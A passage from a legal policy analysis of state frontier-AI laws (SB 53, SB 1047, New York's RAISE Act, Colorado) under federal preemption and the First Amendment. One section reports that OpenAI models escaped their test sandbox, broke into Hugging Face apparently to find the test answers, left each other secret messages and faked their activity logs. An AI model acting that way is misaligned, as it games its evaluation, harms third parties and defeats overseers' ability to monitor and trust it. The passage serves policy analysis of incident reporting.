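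EPIC's objection is right about the statement itself, because a policy statement explains how an agency understands the law and does not bind anyone. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels preempted state suits over inadequate warnings. Courts, not the FTC, would still decide whether a state law conflicted with the FTC Act. The conflict argument would also fit SB 53 poorly. A law that made a chatbot alter truthful answers might conflict with a ban on deception, but SB 53 makes developers publish true information about their safety practices.

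The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could do more to override SB 53 if it had the authority, because a valid FCC regulation, unlike a policy statement, can preempt state law. Executive Order 14365 directed it to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and SB 53 covers nearly the same subject. But Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio, which don't include training an AI model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's attempt to bar state internet rules in an area where it had disclaimed the authority to regulate. No FCC standard for AI models appears to be in force. Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the year's main attempts to override state AI laws lists an executive order, a framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but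 nothing from the FCC.

### One national rule or several state ones

The industry argues that preemption is needed because companies operating nationwide cannot follow conflicting state rules. At a debate on December 1, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that he also worried about states defining AI products differently and about smaller businesses leaving states where the rules cost too much.

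These are reasonable complaints about state technology law in general, but they are weaker for frontier safety laws. Only a few very large companies have to comply, and the three laws are so similar that, apart from Illinois's audit, following all of them mostly means extra filings and fees. That could change if twenty states passed laws with different definitions of an incident.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws of every kind. It is of little use for judging a bill that covers three subjects, because a rule on reporting stolen model weights would hardly slow AI adoption at a hospital or a bank.

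The industry also wants more than uniformity. NetChoice, another trade group, generally supported the June draft but complained to Roll Call about its "aggressive auditing regime" and the risk to trade secrets. A strict federal law would give companies a single rule but could still cost them more than the state laws do.

The states' strongest argument is that Congress has so far passed nothing to replace their laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) said state leaders feared losing the power to respond to AI's worst effects. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption clause, which they expected the industry to "weaponize" in court. Even an unclear clause can help a developer who sues, because the state must spend money defending its law and may be unable to enforce it during the case.

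Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, criticized the three-year limit in the June draft, telling the December audience that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 as introduced in July has no limit, so his point about states being unable to respond to new risks applies even more strongly to it. But Fiefia also said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and left children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That division is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act and would put much of his own bill under federal authority.

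Alan Butler of EPIC proposed that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them, then leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to ordinary conflict preemption. Companies would have a common standard, but states could still go further, so industry would get less certainty than under section 9. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

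## What the laws would lose or gain under another purpose

If a state tries to move its frontier AI law outside a field of safety regulation reserved to the federal government by changing only the law's declared purpose, developers keep the same duties, but a court may disregard the new wording. Changing the law's design gives it a better chance in court, but the law then no longer serves the same function.

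The dilemma is hardest under the statute assumed here, which reserves frontier AI safety to the federal government and exempts no state law. A new purpose would achieve even less under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill lists the duties that states may not impose. But a state could keep any duty that is not on the list.

### Duties that serve two purposes

Some duties fully serve two purposes, so a legislature can rely on the second purpose without changing the wording. A ban on firing employees who report dangers treats those employees fairly and helps officials learn about dangerous models. A ban on false safety claims is similar, because a claim that misleads a regulator will often mislead a buyer too.

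One way to check whether a duty really has a second purpose is to ask whether a legislature unconcerned with catastrophes would have written it. Such a legislature might well ban retaliation or make companies state what a product is for, but it would have no reason to require confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from models a company uses only internally.

Even a duty that passes this test can still be preempted under *Gade*, where a genuine public purpose did not save a rule that directly and substantially regulated worker safety. A required yearly outside audit of a developer's security would protect customers' data as well as the developer's model weights. But the audit would also examine how the company guards against catastrophic misuse, so a court could find that the requirement directly regulates safety. The reply therefore works best for duties that only indirectly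 affect how developers manage catastrophic risk.

### The Hugging Face incident under different laws

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

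SB 53 was in force, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the only kind of critical safety incident it might have been was a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered it arguable whether the models had deceived OpenAI and whether the law's exception for certain tests applied. They thought the required increase in catastrophic risk would be hardest to show because the attack did so little harm.

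California officials reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Evidence published after the hearing makes it easier to argue that OpenAI's agents acted deceptively. In late August the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53's exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED was wrong to report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. A developer could still argue that the incident did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

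The table applies SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and four hypothetical laws to the same facts. The hypothetical safety law would cover any model that escapes its developer's controls, even if it harms nobody. The consumer law would require notice to customers when an AI service fails in a way that endangers them. The employment law would protect any employee or contractor who reports a serious public danger. The procurement clause would cover faults that might affect the state's own use of a model.

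| Version of the law | Would it have required a report? | From whom | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | OpenAI | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | OpenAI | Attorney General | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident |
| Safety (hypothetical) | Yes | OpenAI | Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours |
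| Consumer (hypothetical) | Probably not | OpenAI | Affected customers and the Attorney General | Within 15 days |
| Employment (hypothetical) | No, but it would protect a voluntary report | Any employee or contractor | Attorney General | Whenever the person chose |
| Procurement (hypothetical) | Only if the fault might affect the state's use | OpenAI, as a vendor | The agency that bought the model | By the deadline in the contract |

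The consumer version fits this incident poorly because Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, not a customer whose AI service had failed. One of the models had no customers because it was unreleased. OpenAI had released another, GPT-5.6 Sol, but had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so customers could learn little from the incident about the product they were using. A broader breach-notification law might have required OpenAI to tell residents whose data its agents had accessed, but KQED reported that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data.

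The employment version might have produced the earliest warning. OpenAI has acknowledged it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, so an employee who knew about it could have gone to the Attorney General two months before the July attack. But no employee would have been required to report it, and in May an employee would have found it harder to show reasonable cause to believe the activity endangered the public.

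Under the procurement version, if a state agency used GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would have to decide whether the model could behave the same way with its normal safeguards on. If OpenAI decided it could not, the agency might never hear about the incident.

The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. Attorney General Bonta then opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had notified affected organizations and published its findings.

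The Attorney General can issue subpoenas without SB 53, and a subpoena can obtain much more than the short report SB 53 requires. But he can use one only after he knows there is something to investigate. If Congress reserved the field for federal law, he might also have fewer laws to enforce with what he learned.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has already rejected a stronger frontier AI bill and enacted a weaker one. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly grave harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both bills.

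| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish and follow their own framework |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do so promptly | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Incidents without harm | Covered if they demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | Only certain kinds of deception |
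| Companies that rent out large computing clusters | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold.

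Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to avoiding preemption. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do. He accepted that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

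SB 53 did not resolve his objection to size thresholds, since it still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators did remove most of what the industry disliked. SB 53 itself lost several duties in the legislature, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns". An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030 and required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. It also covered more incidents that had not caused harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

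The Hugging Face attack shows what was lost in the change. SB 1047 covered incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, or technical controls critically failed, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because SB 1047 required neither deception nor actual harm, but OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of critical harm.

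A yearly auditor might also have asked questions that nobody outside OpenAI has answered in public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the attack with OpenAI's permission, but the company limited them to an 18-day period, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had access to unredacted material and a duty to report any failure to comply with the law.

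Some of the abandoned ideas have since gained support. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. CBS News reported that Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape human control.

The history also weakens any attempt to present SB 53 as a consumer law. SB 53's place in the Business and Professions Code is poor evidence of a consumer purpose, because legislators had put SB 1047 in the same division even though SB 1047's title began "Safe and Secure Innovation". A developer could also quote in court the Assembly committee's description of transparency as SB 53's "means of ensuring safety and accountability".

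### Colorado's change from prevention to notice

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence", already had a consumer purpose, at least in name. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

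Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It applies to automated tools that materially influence these decisions and gives the people affected notices and other rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law omits the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Mondaq adds that it also omits mandatory risk-management programs and yearly impact assessments.

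Under the new law, a rejected job applicant has a better chance of learning that an automated tool influenced the decision. But the law no longer requires employers to check the tool for bias before using it. Ordinary civil-rights law still prohibits discrimination, though often it provides a remedy only after someone has suffered discrimination and can prove it.

Cost was a major reason for the rewrite. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and groups worried about the burden on business. Technology companies had warned that the 2024 act would drive them out of the state.

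xAI's lawsuit, which the Justice Department had joined, added pressure. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's attorney general had also said he would not enforce the act that summer while the replacement was pending.

Colorado was not trying mainly to escape field preemption, because no federal statute had occupied the field, but its experience is still useful evidence about the dilemma. The consumer title did not prevent xAI's lawsuit, and the state made the law less vulnerable to challenge by removing duties. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the lawsuit could still delay the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

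### What the First Amendment allows a state to make developers publish

The First Amendment limits when a government can make a company speak, whatever Congress does about preemption. Courts are often more lenient toward disclosure requirements meant to benefit consumers, but only for some kinds of information.

The lenient rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to discipline him for the omission. Under that decision, a state may require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several courts, including the Ninth Circuit, have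 since allowed disclosure requirements that serve other public interests, such as health.

The Court showed the limits of that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had made licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services, not the centers', and the subject was controversial. A separate requirement that unlicensed centers disclose their status failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had not shown a real problem and required the notice in as many as 13 languages.

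The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to SB 53. It made large social media companies report to the California Attorney General on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state published the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, because the requirements went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction and made companies state opinions on politically contested subjects.

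A developer could argue that SB 53 does much the same by requiring developers to publish how they define and manage catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. California would answer that a company's testing and security procedures are facts about its product and business. That answer is reasonable for test results but harder to apply to a developer's judgment about which capabilities could become catastrophic.

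Requiring confidential reports can still raise First Amendment problems. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and give the assessments to the state on request. Although California pointed out that the assessments were not public, the court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because businesses had to form and record opinions about the content children might see. SB 53's confidential summaries deal with a model's dangers, not the content of lawful speech, so the case does not settle whether requiring them is constitutional.

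xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, is now testing how far these rules protect AI laws. In March 2026 a federal trial court refused to block it. The court treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on what it produces, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a state to satisfy than the strict scrutiny xAI wanted, the trade publication PPC Land reported. It also found that xAI had described its alleged trade secrets too generally.

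xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California argued that AB 2013 served an important interest in transparency and helped consumers, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. No decision appears to have followed by early December, and judges' questions at a hearing are an unreliable guide to how they will rule.

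Some legal experts fear that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could invalidate AI transparency laws beyond those on training data, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling for California would help SB 53's public transparency reports more than its other disclosures, because the trial court's reasoning depends on informing potential users, who never see the incident reports or summaries of internal risks.

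A consumer purpose can therefore help a state defend a public disclosure, but giving up the safety purpose can weaken that defense. Vermont once required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. It defended the law by citing consumers' desire to know, and did not claim that the hormone endangered health. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit held that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel the labels. The court later limited that decision to laws justified only by consumer curiosity.

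New York is in the Second Circuit, so its lawyers would have to address *Amestoy*. In defending the RAISE Act, they would want to play down catastrophic risk to avoid preemption but stress it to satisfy the First Amendment, because preventing mass casualties is a much stronger reason for compelling disclosure than consumer curiosity. A developer could quote each argument against the other. The state could avoid the contradiction by showing that buyers need the information to prevent financial losses or protect their data, but only for disclosures that help them do so.

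Both bodies of law push a state toward publishing basic product facts. A list of supported languages, for example, is easy to defend on both grounds because it is uncontroversial and contains no information about catastrophic risk, but it also does little to prevent a catastrophe.

### Internal models, expertise and confidentiality

The largest loss under a consumer or procurement design would be information about models that developers use only internally. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their most capable models themselves before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They also think the gap between internal and public models may grow as companies use AI to speed up their research. If it does, a law limited to products on sale would miss more of the risk each year.

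An employment law could preserve some of the access to internal information that SB 53 provides through frameworks and confidential summaries, because a protected employee can report on an unreleased model. But officials would learn of a danger only if an employee recognized it and chose to report it.

SB 53 provides less information than its text suggests, so the practical loss might be modest at first. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The emergency office told Mission Local that legislators had not meant every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reportable. A state that replaced these rules would give up a source of information that might become valuable, especially if the legislature widened the definition of an incident.

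A new purpose would usually also mean a different agency. Developers now submit their reports to Cal OES through a confidential channel, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes alongside the office's other work on cyber threats. A consumer-protection lawyer would ask whether a company had misled its customers, and a purchasing officer would ask whether the product worked. Neither would normally judge whether an odd test result was an early sign of a wider danger.

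Moving reports to the Attorney General would also have an advantage, because that office can investigate and sue companies. SB 53 requires the emergency office to review incident reports but does not expressly allow it to demand further details. A report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving agencies the power to investigate and to write more detailed rules.

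Confidentiality would be harder to replace. A developer can tell the emergency office about a security weakness before fixing it, and the report is exempt from public-records requests. A notice to thousands of customers would soon reach attackers, so the developer would probably leave out the details that officials most need. A state could delay the notice until the developer had fixed the weakness, but customers would then learn about the danger later.

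Secrecy also limits who can act on the information or check it. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but does not expressly permit the same for summaries of internal risks. Arnold and Llerena argue that this kind of information is of little use if it stays in a state agency that lacks the means to act on it. Outside researchers could help explain the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published details. A consumer law that made companies publish some of this information would let more people check the companies' claims.

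### Private lawsuits and wider coverage

A redesigned law could also give customers powers that SB 53 does not. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties for failing to publish a framework or report an incident. A consumer law could let customers sue to recover what they paid for a service whose safety the developer had misrepresented. They could then demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which might reveal far more than an incident report.

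Giving a law a consumer purpose would not automatically allow private lawsuits. Colorado's new law is a consumer law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's unfair-competition law lets people sue only if they have lost money or property, which excludes most people who face a catastrophic risk that has not yet harmed them. Hugging Face could not have used a law limited to customers either, because its complaint was that someone else's AI had broken into its systems. It would have to rely on more general laws, such as those on unauthorized access to computers.

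The other gain is wider coverage. A consumer law could cover developers below SB 53's computing threshold and businesses that build risky products on someone else's model. This would partly address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model in a high-risk setting can be more dangerous than a large one performing basic tasks. A general employment law would also protect contractors and people who work for smaller developers.

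California could obtain these benefits while keeping SB 53. It could pass separate consumer, employment and procurement laws, each with duties suited to its purpose, and widen SB 53's incident rule. If Congress later reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government, the separate laws would have a better chance of surviving than a rewritten SB 53. But they would not replace the reports SB 53 requires on internal models, so state officials would need a federal law requiring the federal government to collect this information and share it with the states.
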